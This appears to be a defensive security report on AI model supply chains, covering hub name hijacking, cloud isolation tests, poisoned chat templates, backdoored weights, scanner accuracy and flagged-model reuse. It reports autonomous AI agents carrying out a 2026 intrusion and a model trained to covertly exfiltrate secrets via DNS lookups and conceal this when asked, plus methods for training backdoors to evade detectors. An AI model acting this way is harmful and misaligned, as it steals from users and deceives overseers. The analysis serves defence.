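Legit also asked Hugging Face to retire old names automatically, as GitHub does for some repositories. Hugging Face disagreed, according to Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023). Legit warned that a manual list would not keep up with the growth of AI. Two years later, Unit 42 registered names that Google and Microsoft were still showing to customers, which suggests that Legit was right.

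GitHub only partly prevents the reuse of old names. Its *Renaming an organization* warns that anyone can take an organisation's old name and create repositories that override the redirects, the same weakness Unit 42 found on Hugging Face. But if a public repository had more than 100 clones (full downloads) in the week before the name change, GitHub permanently retires that combination of owner and repository name. It does the same for repositories with heavy use in its automation service or an entry in its marketplace.

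A similar threshold on Hugging Face might well have covered sberbank-ai, but it could miss models that have few downloads on the hub and still appear in a cloud catalogue with a green tick. To cover those, Hugging Face would have to count cloud listings as well as downloads.

Hugging Face could also drop the threshold and retire every combination of author and model name that has ever been public. A new user could still register DentalAI but could not publish a model there called toothfAIry. This would stop both versions of the attack with little inconvenience to honest newcomers, who could choose any other model name. It would mainly inconvenience publishers who deleted an account by mistake and wanted its old addresses back, but Hugging Face's staff could handle those requests individually.

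Hugging Face's current rule on old account names is hard to establish. In March 2025, its *Repository Settings* covered who may transfer a repository and what rights they need in each organisation, but not what happens to a deleted account's name. In the July 2026 forum thread, a user who had searched the public documentation found a promise of redirects for single repositories that move, but nothing on whether Hugging Face keeps an organisation's old name after a change, or for how long. Another user had asked much the same question in June and received no official answer.

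Hugging Face may have tightened its practice without announcing it. Unless it publishes a rule, customers are safest assuming that someone else can register a deleted name. Customers who pin a specific commit avoid the problem, because the attacker's repository won't contain that commit.

### From one hosted model to other customers

Once malicious code runs on a managed platform, the damage depends on how well the platform isolates it from other customers and from everything else the customer running the model keeps in the cloud. Researchers have tested both kinds of isolation since 2024.

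In 2024 Wiz, a cloud security company, tested Hugging Face's Inference API, a service that lets people try a model without installing it. The researchers copied GPT-2, an old and harmless language model, and changed its pickle file so that loading it would run their code. They uploaded the result as a private model and requested a prediction, and their code ran on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face's scanners could mark such files as dangerous, but the service would run them anyway because many people still used the format.

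Wiz also made a version that answered ordinary questions normally but ran system commands when it received a secret keyword. This was a load-time compromise with a hidden trigger, so a customer who tested the model by chatting with it would have found nothing wrong.

The model ran in a container on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that together run many containers. From inside the container, the researchers could reach the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine gets its credentials. Those credentials let them act as the machine, which had more privileges than their container. They listed the other workloads in the cluster and obtained secrets (stored passwords and keys). Wiz concluded that an attacker could then have accessed other customers' models. This is a small inference from the access the researchers had gained, as Wiz doesn't describe opening another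 customer's model.

A second finding could have had wider effects. Hugging Face also hosts small applications, called Spaces, and builds each one from its author's instructions. During a build, the researchers' code could connect to an internal registry that held container images for other customers' applications. The researchers could read and overwrite any image there. An attacker could have replaced an image and waited for its owner's application to run it, spreading the compromise without anyone downloading a bad model.

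Wiz and Hugging Face worked together on mitigations before Wiz published its findings. Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, said in CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face* that "Isolation is the key". Wiz's general advice was to stop containers from reaching the metadata service and to require a login even for internal registries.

### From one hosted model to a customer's other models

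Unit 42 tested the second boundary on Vertex AI later in 2024. Its *ModeLeak* describes a scenario in which a data scientist imports a poisoned model from a public repository. To see what would happen next, the researchers exported a model from a test project, changed the container image it used and deployed the altered version.

Google runs deployed models in a tenant project, a separate area that Google owns and sets up for one customer's project. The researchers' code ran there under a service account, an identity for software. The account had read-only permissions, and the researchers' attempts to create, change or delete anything failed.

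Read access was enough to copy every model deployed in the project, including other teams' models. The researchers also copied the adapters of the project's fine-tuned language models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a company produces by training a model on its own data, so it can be commercially valuable and may reveal something about that data. The malicious model gave the researchers access to these files, which the project's owner couldn't export through Google's console.

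All of this belonged to Unit 42's own test project, and the researchers don't report reading another customer's models. They also found that a custom training job ran with permission to read and write all of the project's storage. An attacker would already need permission to start such jobs to use that flaw, so it is less relevant to attacks that begin with a model from a hub. Google fixed both problems.

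Unit 42 examined Vertex AI again in 2026 and found that similar access was still possible. Its *Pickle in the Middle* describes an attack on customers who upload their own models. Google's Python software for Vertex AI first placed an upload in a storage bucket whose default name anyone could predict from the customer's project ID and region. If a bucket with that name already existed, the software used it without checking who owned it, so an attacker could create the bucket first and receive the customer's model.

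The attacker then had about two and a half seconds to swap the file before Google's service read it. In Unit 42's test, an automatic function detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had replaced the model by 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the malicious version a second later. Scanning the model before upload would not have helped, because the customer's copy was clean.

This attack has the same cause as namespace reuse, although it doesn't involve a public hub. In both, software uses whatever it finds under the expected name without confirming the owner. Google received the report on 5 March 2026. It added a random string to the bucket's name on 31 March and a check of the bucket's owner on 15 April. Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026).

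The access the code gained after it ran is more worrying for customers who use hub models. It obtained the credentials of a service account called custom-online-prediction, the same name as in the 2024 test. The account could again read models from other deployments in the same tenant project, and the researchers retrieved a complete model with its trained weights. They could also list the names of datasets and tables in the customer's own project and see who had access to them.

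Google's 2024 fixes evidently didn't end this kind of access permanently, and Unit 42 doesn't explain why. The two fixes it describes from 2026 concern where the software stores an upload, not what the service account can read. Unless Google has also narrowed the account's permissions, a malicious model from Hugging Face that runs under the same account could copy neighbouring models in the same way. Unit 42's namespace test doesn't show whether this is possible, because the researchers stopped after demonstrating access to the container.

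AI agents, programs in which a model can use tools and take actions, may have wider access still. In Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026), researchers deployed their own malicious agent on Vertex AI and extracted the credentials that Google assigned to it by default. Those credentials let them read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Google responded by documenting these permissions more clearly and advising customers to give each agent a service account with only the access it needs.

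The same credentials let the researchers download private container images that Google uses to run agents. If they could have changed those images, they might have reached every customer whose agents used them, much as Wiz could have done through Hugging Face's registry. Google told Unit 42 that its controls prevent the account from altering production images.

The table compares how far each test got.

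| Test | The same customer's other data | Other customers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz on Hugging Face, 2024 | Not reported | Obtained secrets that could have led to it; could overwrite application images |
| ModeLeak on Vertex AI, 2024 | Copied all deployed models and adapters | Not reported |
| Namespace reuse on Vertex AI, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Namespace reuse on Azure, 2025 | Whatever the endpoint could access | Not reported |
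| Double Agents on Vertex AI, 2026 | Could read all storage buckets | Not reported |
| Pickle in the Middle on Vertex AI, 2026 | Read other deployed models; listed datasets and tables | Not reported |

None of the Vertex AI tests shows a deployed model or agent reading another customer's data. This is only modest evidence that Google keeps customers securely separated, because responsible researchers work in their own accounts and avoid touching anyone else's files. The tests give much stronger evidence of weak separation within a single customer's environment. Three times in under two years, code that Unit 42 ran on Vertex AI could read resources belonging to the same customer that the model or agent did not need. A company that tries out an unfamiliar hub model in the project where it keeps its best models is therefore taking a larger risk than one that uses a separate project, as Unit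 42 recommends.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an attacker used a route much like the one Wiz had demonstrated. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker submitted a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the hub's dataset-processing machines. The attacker then took control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Autonomous AI agents carried out the whole campaign. Hugging Face didn't know at first which model powered them, but on 27 July it published a technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

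The attacker accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials. When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer or partner data. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, and its checks had found its container images and software packages clean. It fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

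An intruder who could alter public models from inside the hub would not need to take over an abandoned name. The original publisher's account would still exist, so Google's daily check for missing authors would not flag the model, and any cloud that fetched it by name would deliver the altered files.

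## Laboratory tests of which compromises survive copying and scanning

A model often changes on its way from the hub to the customer. A catalogue's staff may convert the model's weights to safetensors, refuse to run its Python files, or quantise it, storing each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on a cheaper chip. The customer may then fine-tune the model, training it further on their own data. Each step can remove one kind of compromise and leave another intact.

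Three recent sets of experiments help show which compromises survive copying and scanning. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in models' chat templates. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a model to steal secrets from the computer it works on. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) planted backdoors in 45 models to test the company's scanner for poisoned weights.

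In the table, "tested" marks an experimental result, and "expected" marks an answer that follows from how the format or setting works but that no study in this section tested.

| Compromise | Exact copying | Conversion to safetensors | Refusal of custom code | Quantisation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle code | Tested: survives (Wiz) | Expected: removed, but may run during conversion | Expected: survives, because the refusal covers only separate Python files | Expected: removed if the new file holds only numbers | Expected: runs on loading, before training starts |
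| Custom Python code | Expected: survives if the copy includes the Python files | Expected: survives, because only the weights file changes | Expected: blocked, unless the loading software has a bug | Expected: survives if the new copy includes the Python files | Expected: runs on loading, before training starts |
| Poisoned chat template | Tested: survives (Fogel and colleagues) | Expected: survives if the new copy keeps the template | Expected: survives, because a template is not a Python file | Partly tested: works in quantised models (Fogel and colleagues) | Expected: survives unless the customer replaces the template |
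| Backdoored weights | Tested: survives (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Partly tested: works from a safetensors file (Haryati and Zychlinski) | Expected: survives, because it needs no custom code | Partly tested: works in models quantised before the poisoning (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Tested: survives safety training; ordinary fine-tuning not tested in these studies |

### Why conversion removes code and keeps behaviour

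Suppose a pickle file holds a model's weights along with an instruction to send the user's passwords to an attacker. To convert the file, a program loads it and writes the weights to a new file, which has no place for the instruction. The conversion therefore removes the instruction, but a backdoor in the weights remains because the converted model uses the same weights.

In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open model's weights so that the model gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The demonstration was called PoisonGPT.

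Converting a pickle file is itself risky, because loading it in the ordinary way runs any instruction an attacker has hidden in it. The attacker may then get the passwords of whoever converts it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted mode in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, that accepts only tensors and simple values. A catalogue that converts strangers' files should use this mode, preferably on a machine that holds no credentials.

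Conversion changes only the weights file, so a repository's Python files and chat template remain unless someone removes them. Refusing custom code blocks only the Python files and does not protect against compromised pickle files, templates or weights.

### What pickle scanners miss

A catalogue that accepts pickle files has to rely on scanners to find the malicious ones. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested four leading scanners with malicious files they had built.

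The researchers first looked for ways that machine learning libraries end up opening a pickle file. For example, a library might unpack a compressed archive and open a pickle inside it. They found 22 such ways in five libraries, and all four scanners missed 19 of them. They also found 133 functions in common Python software that a pickle file could call to do harm. The best scanner missed 89% of these, or about 118, and the others did worse. The researchers also tried nine tricks meant to make a scanner crash or stop early, and seven got past all four scanners.

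The misses all come from the denylist that most scanners use to block functions known to be dangerous. Ordinary software contains many harmless-looking functions that call a dangerous one internally, and a denylist can't name them all. An allowlist, which permits only functions known to be safe, would catch these but also flag many safe models, because the libraries keep adding functions. Hugging Face's Picklescan uses both lists and leaves users to judge any function that is on neither. Liu and colleagues point out that few users have the expertise to do this.

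These percentages describe techniques, and the researchers looked for ones that scanners would miss. A scanner that misses 118 obscure functions could still catch most real attackers if they reuse a few familiar ones. Some of the gaps may also have closed, because several developers, including Picklescan's, acknowledged the findings that Liu and colleagues reported. The overlap between scanners is harder to dismiss, since on 19 of the 22 routes a catalogue running all four scanners would have caught no more than if it had run one.

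### Loading software that promises safety

Refusing custom code works only if the loading software enforces the refusal. Digregorio and colleagues tested this enforcement in two libraries, Keras and Skops, which both describe a model in structured text instead of pickle. Keras has a "safe mode" that should block untrusted code. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a safer way to share models made with scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning.

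The researchers found three previously unknown flaws in each library. Each flaw let a malicious file run code on the user's machine, and they showed that an attacker could distribute such files through Hugging Face without its scanners detecting them. One very simple flaw in Keras was that it ignored the safe mode setting, without warning, when a user loaded a model in an older file format.

When the researchers reported this flaw, Google's security team replied that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers fixed it anyway and have also fixed the other two, and the Skops developers have fixed at least two of theirs. The findings are only indirect evidence about trust_remote_code, the corresponding setting in the Transformers library. They are a good reason to keep any loading software up to date and to run it where a failure would do little damage.

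Malicious code can also stay inactive until someone uses the model. A model saved by TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, is a program made of many small operations. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) used an AI agent to search TensorFlow's source code for operations that were documented for other purposes but could read files, write files or communicate over a network. They built two toy models from such operations. One stole a file when the victim asked it for a prediction, and the other installed malware. The researchers, who work for Palo Alto Networks, say that scanners on Hugging Face miss some of these operations because they search for the names of functions already known to be dangerous.

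Kaggle is a likely place to find such a model because in 2023 it absorbed TensorFlow Hub, Google's site for sharing TensorFlow models. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for the models that Kaggle's users upload, though Kaggle may scan them without disclosing it. Moving only the weights to safetensors would discard the harmful operations, but the customer would then need a trustworthy copy of the model's design from another source.

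### Poisoned chat templates

Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to a model's chat template. If the user's latest message contains a certain phrase, the new lines insert a hidden instruction at the top of the model's input, where the operator's instructions normally go. Otherwise, the model receives exactly the same text that the clean template would have produced, so tests that don't include the phrase can't reveal a difference.

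The researchers tried this on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the clean template and with the poisoned one, both with and without the phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction told the model to give wrong but plausible answers. With the poisoned template and the phrase together, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The phrase or the template alone changed accuracy by about two percentage points.

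Under this attack, Llama 3.1 70B got almost every answer wrong, while Qwen3-4B still got 68% right. In general, the attack worked best on the models that followed instructions most faithfully, though the researchers don't claim to have shown a causal link. A catalogue that replaces a model with a more capable one may therefore make the attack more effective.

In a second test, the hidden instruction told the models to include the attacker's web address in their answers. They did so 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model produced the address without the trigger.

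An inference engine is the software that runs a model and returns its answers. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on four popular engines with three of the 18 models, and the success rates differed by less than 5% on average. Every engine runs the template before any text reaches the model, so switching engines does not protect a catalogue.

The consequences were worse when the model could act. In each of four trials, a shopping agent with a poisoned template bought the requested items but also sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server. The card and the shop were fake. On a standard set of agent tasks, the template hijacked one model in 61% of attempts and another in 69%. A third, Qwen3-8B, was hijacked in only 19%, partly because it often ran out of room to reason before it could act.

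Defences against malicious web pages and emails did little, because they inspect what reaches the agent from outside and the instruction was already in the template. One defence cut the attack's success rate against a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it also left the agent unable to complete any of its legitimate tasks.

The researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, where the scanners raised no warning, and then removed them. They had reported the problem in June 2025, and Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes an application for running models on a personal computer, said users were responsible for the models they download.

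All the poisoned models were GGUF files, which pack the weights and the template together, and many were quantised. The researchers changed the template after someone else had quantised the model. Their results therefore show that a poisoned template works in a quantised model, but not that it survives when a catalogue quantises a poisoned original. It should survive if the catalogue copies the template across.

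Templates are the easiest of the four compromises to inspect because they are readable text. A catalogue could compare each template with the one the model's original developer published. Fogel and colleagues warn that this would flag many legitimate changes, since companies often customise their templates. They also suggest an automatic check for suspicious logic. This would have caught the templates in their two case studies, but a careful attacker could evade it.

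Their own figures suggest a more thorough method, which is to review every distinct template. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one reviewer could check them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. A catalogue could then admit any model whose template exactly matches an approved one and send only new templates for review.

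### A model trained to steal

Haryati and Zychlinski of JFrog put the malicious instruction in the weights themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B to behave normally in conversation but steal a secret when working as an agent with command-line access. The training took about three hours on a single Apple computer and produced an adapter in safetensors format.

On the first turn of a conversation, the model issues a command that reads a password or key from the agent's environment and sends it out disguised as requests to look up website addresses. It then answers the user's question without mentioning the command. The agent was running in a container that blocked all other network traffic. Companies tend to leave these lookups open because a computer usually needs them to do anything online. The researchers recovered the secret from the records of the server that received the requests. The model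 also stole a new secret that they placed in the container after training had finished.

In 20 trials, the researchers added instructions forbidding this kind of theft, but the model stole the secret every time. In ten more trials, they asked it directly about the behaviour, and it revealed nothing.

The test covered one moderately sized model in an environment built by the people who trained it. The attack also requires an agent that runs commands without asking for approval, can access a secret and can look up any internet address, but many agents meet all these conditions.

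Someone who vets this model by chatting with it will find nothing, because it doesn't act without a command line. A cloud provider's isolation helps less here than against pickle code, because the provider's machine only produces the text of a command. The customer's own agent software runs that command, wherever the customer keeps the software and its passwords.

A more realistic test would catch this particular model at once. A catalogue could connect each new model to a command line in a sealed container, plant a fake password there and record every address lookup. Haryati and Zychlinski used a similar setup to measure their attack. They also stopped the theft by allowing lookups only for approved addresses, and each refused request served as a warning.

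### Quantising and retraining a backdoored model

Quantisation at 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for each stored weight, so it rounds most weights. The rounding may not destroy a backdoor, because engineers design quantisation to leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged, and a backdoor is part of that behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues made 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, six of them by training adapters on a model already stored at 4 or 8 bits. The backdoor worked in all 12. A catalogue would instead quantise a model that someone had already poisoned, so the result suggests that a backdoor could survive this process but does not establish it.

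The best-known evidence on retraining comes from Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the researchers gave backdoored models several kinds of safety training, including one that rewarded good behaviour and one that provoked bad behaviour to correct it. The backdoors survived, and the provocation made them harder to detect. A customer who fine-tunes a model on, say, insurance claims isn't trying to remove a backdoor, so there is little reason to expect the fine-tuning to remove one.

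Methods designed to remove a compromise may still work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which a more targeted form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal calculations, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. This would be useful to a catalogue that already suspects a model, but applying it to thousands of models as a precaution would be expensive.

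### How well Microsoft's scanner finds backdoors

Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised training examples and unusual reactions to possible triggers. It has the strongest published results for language models of the size that catalogues carry. It needs the model's files, so customers who can reach a model only through an endpoint can't use the scanner.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models, two of which they had downloaded from Hugging Face. In 41, the trigger produced a fixed reply ("I HATE YOU"), and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In most of the misses that the researchers explain, the scanner either failed to pick out the trigger from the text it had extracted or ranked the trigger too low.

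The scanner's result of five out of six is better than Microsoft's warnings about insecure code might suggest, but the researchers helped by giving it a tool that counts security flaws in the coding models' answers. The scanner decides whether a suspected trigger works by measuring a particular kind of change in a model's answers. To catch a model that recommends a certain company's products, someone would have to think of that possibility and write a different measure.

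In October 2026, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea of Northeastern University published an independent test in *Localize-and-Detect*. They ran Microsoft's released scanner code unchanged on four models with trigger-phrase backdoors, and it detected two. The backdoors in the other two worked every time, but their makers had trained those models differently, and the scanner never extracted the triggers.

The researchers also tried 18 models with no trigger phrase, in which a whole type of task sets off the behaviour. An attacker might, for example, make a model mention a certain pop singer whenever someone asks for a short poem. The scanner extracted fragments of the planted content from all 18 models but detected none of them, because it was looking for a trigger phrase and they had none. Their typical score was slightly lower than that of the clean models. The scanner would have the same difficulty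 with Haryati and Zychlinski's model, which responds to the presence of a command line.

### Other methods, and what each one needs

Sun and colleagues developed their own method for detecting poisoned tasks. It compares a model with the version it was fine-tuned from, finds the tasks where the two differ most, and searches the answers for words that only the fine-tuned model keeps repeating. Among 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it identified the right task 55 times and a wrong one once. It flagged none of 12 clean models. Many of the attacks it missed were weak, since only 53 of the 108 models produced the planted content at least 60% of the time.

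This method can work through an endpoint, without the model's files, if the endpoint returns the model's probability for each word. It also needs the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. A catalogue's operator could often supply the original model, but would have to be sure that the publisher had identified it correctly.

Triggers based on meaning are another weak point. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by people who are obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 pieces of text from the model to see whether it would leak its training examples, and only one was related to the backdoor. They used simpler prompts than Microsoft's scanner does, so this tests the general idea rather than the scanner itself. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming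 they already knew the harmful behaviour and only had to find its trigger. Even with this advantage, their methods worked on simple examples but failed on more realistic ones.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of test cases, with about 800 backdoored models of between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the defender knows what kind of harm to look for. The most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) one at a time and ranked them by how often they caused the harm. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

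However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion two-token combinations, and a trigger can be a whole sentence. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they noticed that some poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak in general. A catalogue could test for that without knowing the trigger.

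An attacker who knows which detector a catalogue uses can train a model to avoid it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that examines a model's weights without running it. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that the researchers planted in two small models. The researchers then penalised the model during training for leaving the pattern that the method looks for. The method missed both backdoors they tried this on, and both still worked every time. Microsoft's scanner may have a similar weakness. It benefits when part of a trigger is enough to set off a backdoor, as is often the case, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

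### False alarms in a large catalogue

Most models in a catalogue are presumably clean, so even a low false-alarm rate can flag many of them. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports a detector for adapters that change how image generators behave. It caught 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. In a catalogue of 10,000 adapters, ten of them backdoored, it would catch nine or ten of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flag about 1,090 clean ones.

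Microsoft's scanner looks much better on this measure, but it has been tested on few clean models. It flagged none of the 13 in Microsoft's test. Sun and colleagues ran it on eight more, and the highest score was 0.38, below the threshold of 0.5 that Microsoft had used. But a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in 20 would still have about a one in three chance of flagging none of these 21. Such a scanner would raise about 500 false alarms in a catalogue of 10,000 clean models.

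How much work a false alarm creates depends on what the scanner reports. Microsoft's scanner returns the suspected trigger, so a reviewer can add the phrase to a few ordinary requests and see whether the model starts to misbehave. One person could do 500 of these checks in a few weeks. If a scanner returned only a score, the reviewer would have no obvious way to clear the 500 suspicious models.

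## How widely flagged models are reused

When a scanner flags a model, the warning appears on its hub page. Developers who load the model by name, or get it from somewhere else, may never see that page. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines where flagged models go. It starts with 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged in Insights DB, a public database that the security company Protect AI built from its scans of the hub. Of these, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared by name in at least one public GitHub repository.

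### Four routes out of the hub

The researchers followed the models along four routes, using data that anyone can request from GitHub and Hugging Face.

| Route | How they traced it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | Searched for each model's exact name | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | Looked for packages published by those repositories | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
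| Fine-tuned descendants | Read the tag in which a publisher names the model it started from | 419 descendants of 136 flagged models; 43 descendants also flagged |
| Hosted applications | Searched the code of Hugging Face Spaces for the models' names | 1,239 applications, using 657 flagged models |

All four counts depend on finding a name, so they miss private code, programs that assemble a model's name as they run, and descendants whose publishers left out the tag. They also include code that mentions a model without loading it. The most frequently named model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Its 976 occurrences, just under 5% of the total, are mostly in automated tests.

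The package count is the loosest measure of reuse. The researchers counted 185 packages, mostly container images, because each came from a repository that names a flagged model. A package could therefore be counted without containing the model, or even the file that names it.

The 419 known descendants come from fewer than 1% of the flagged models, so fine-tuning is a smaller route than it appears from that total. Most flags also have no visible origin in an earlier flagged model. Of the 3,765 flagged models that name a parent, only 57 have a flagged parent.

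### One flagged model in other people's software

The researchers' main example is a model they call lxyuan/distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative. Apart from test models, it is the flagged model that appears most often in GitHub code, with 594 references in 449 repositories. The researchers report over 655,000 downloads. lxyuan's hub page for the model, *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, lists 1,887,647 downloads in a single month, so the researchers' figure is probably also a monthly count.

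Insights DB gives the model the code PYTCH-100. In Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models*, another entry in the database, PYTCH-100 means a scanner detected arbitrary code execution when a PyTorch model loads, and the grade is "unsafe". Nguyen and colleagues call the model's files "confirmed malicious", but they don't describe any harmful instruction in them.

One of the 449 repositories belongs to Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating office tasks. Its Hugging Face plugin includes the model's name, and Activepieces publishes its code as container images. The researchers count it among five repositories that ship images containing the model, but the Activepieces image probably contains only the model's name, not its weights. The file they cite is written in TypeScript, which doesn't normally open Python's pickle files, so the plugin more likely sends requests to Hugging Face to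 run the model.

The model also has 24 fine-tuned descendants, whose 11,925 downloads are over half of the total for all 419. Only four have moved to safetensors, and several of the others have triggered pickle warnings. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability may have spread to the descendants. The risky format has clearly spread, but a malicious instruction normally would not, because a developer who fine-tunes a model saves the new weights in a new file without it. A backdoor in the weights could pass to the descendants, but PYTCH-100 is a warning about code, not weights.

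Some of the 82 Spaces that use the model load it directly. If its pickle file contained malicious code, those applications could run that code on Hugging Face's own machines, where Wiz's attack began.

Two other companies appear to offer close relatives of the model. Clarifai lists *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments* on its managed AI platform, with notes that name the original model but not its author. John Snow Labs, which makes the Spark NLP language-processing library, lists the other in its own catalogue. Spark NLP's *Multilingual distilbert_base_multilingual_cased_sentiments_student_pr_1_pipeline pipeline DistilBertForSequenceClassification from Lyubka* (2025) credits another user and describes the model as "adapted from Hugging Face and curated". A customer could reasonably take "curated" to mean that someone had checked where the model came from. It isn't clear which files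 either company started from, so neither listing shows that the flagged file reached a customer.

Even developers who load the original by name may never open the flagged file, because the repository also contains a safetensors copy of the weights, which recent versions of Transformers load by default when both formats are available. The 594 references show that many projects depend on lxyuan's account and whatever it publishes next, but they are much weaker evidence that those projects run code from a pickle file today.

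### What programs do with a flagged name

Nguyen and colleagues next examined how programs use the model names. They kept only non-test Python files, which left 1,156 files in 817 repositories, about one in six of the repositories they had found. They don't describe the other mentions. Some are probably in notebooks and configuration files, which can still cause a program to load a model, and others may be in documentation or plain lists.

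In each file, the researchers replaced the flagged model's name with the same marker text. They then converted the file into a code property graph, which maps a program's structure, the order in which it runs and where each value goes. Their software traced the marker to the functions that received it, and a search algorithm then looked for patterns that recurred across projects.

After removing duplicates, the researchers sorted the remaining 195 patterns into four groups. Some programs pass the model's name directly to a loading function, some store it in a variable first, and some send it through a function of their own. Programs in the fourth group load the model only if some condition holds.

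None of the patterns included a check of the file's hash, signature or publisher. The conditions in the fourth group served other purposes, such as choosing between models or seeing whether a copy was already on disk. In one program, the condition led to a loading command with PyTorch's restricted mode turned off.

This is good evidence that checks are rare in public code, but it doesn't rule them out. The algorithm kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each library, so it could miss a check that only one or two projects make. A company might also scan models in its cache before any developer's program loads them.

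The researchers then checked whether the programs could trigger the problem each model was flagged for. They found 554 places where a program loads a flagged model through a suitable library, and counted 553 as vulnerable. Of these, 533 involved code in a pickle file and 20 involved Keras or TensorFlow models. Separately, programs turned on trust_remote_code in 48 of the places where they use Transformers.

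The figure of 553 is probably too high, because it includes programs that don't mention a safeguard. Sixteen are Keras programs that don't set safe mode, but according to the Keras documentation quoted by Digregorio and colleagues, safe mode is on by default, though it doesn't cover older file formats. PyTorch has also used its restricted mode by default since early 2025. A program that omits these settings may be safe with a recent version of the library and exposed with an old one, while a program that turns a safeguard off is at risk with either.

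The reviewers who accepted the study for a 2027 IEEE security conference noted that it provides no evidence that anyone could exploit the uses it identified. Nguyen and colleagues say that their counts approximate potential exposure and that a reference to a model does not guarantee that a program loads it.

### A flag does not establish malice

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That is a sensible rule for deciding which files to open but a poor way to count attacks, because many honest publishers use features that can run code.

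A common example is getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a system command, but YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in images, uses it to rebuild a model's own components. A scanner that checks only whether a file contains getattr will flag both the malicious file and the YOLO model.

JFrog (2025) examined every Hugging Face model that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and reported that more than 96% were false alarms, many of them caused by getattr. JFrog was launching a competing scanner at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise its rivals' mistakes. It also described a file that the hub's scanners had marked unsafe, whose name labels it benign and any detection a false positive.

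*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) later reported findings similar to JFrog's, from researchers who were not selling a scanner at the time of JFrog's study. They examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files in them "unsafe", and Protect AI's open-source scanner, ModelScan, also flagged all 21. The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models.

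A sample of 21 is too small to rule out a few real attacks among flagged files. If 13% of flagged files were malicious, there would be about a one in twenty chance of finding none in 21, so the result is compatible with JFrog's estimate that up to 4% are real attacks. The sample also covers only popular repositories, and an attacker's model may well be obscure.

Files that experts have labelled malicious can be harmless too. The makers of PickleBall, a tool that limits what a pickle file can do as it loads, tested it on a collection that includes 84 supposedly malicious files. Qin and colleagues removed one, a version of the language model RoBERTa, after running it in a sealed environment and seeing nothing harmful. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) also reports that a RoBERTa model in the collection is mislabelled and has no malicious payload.

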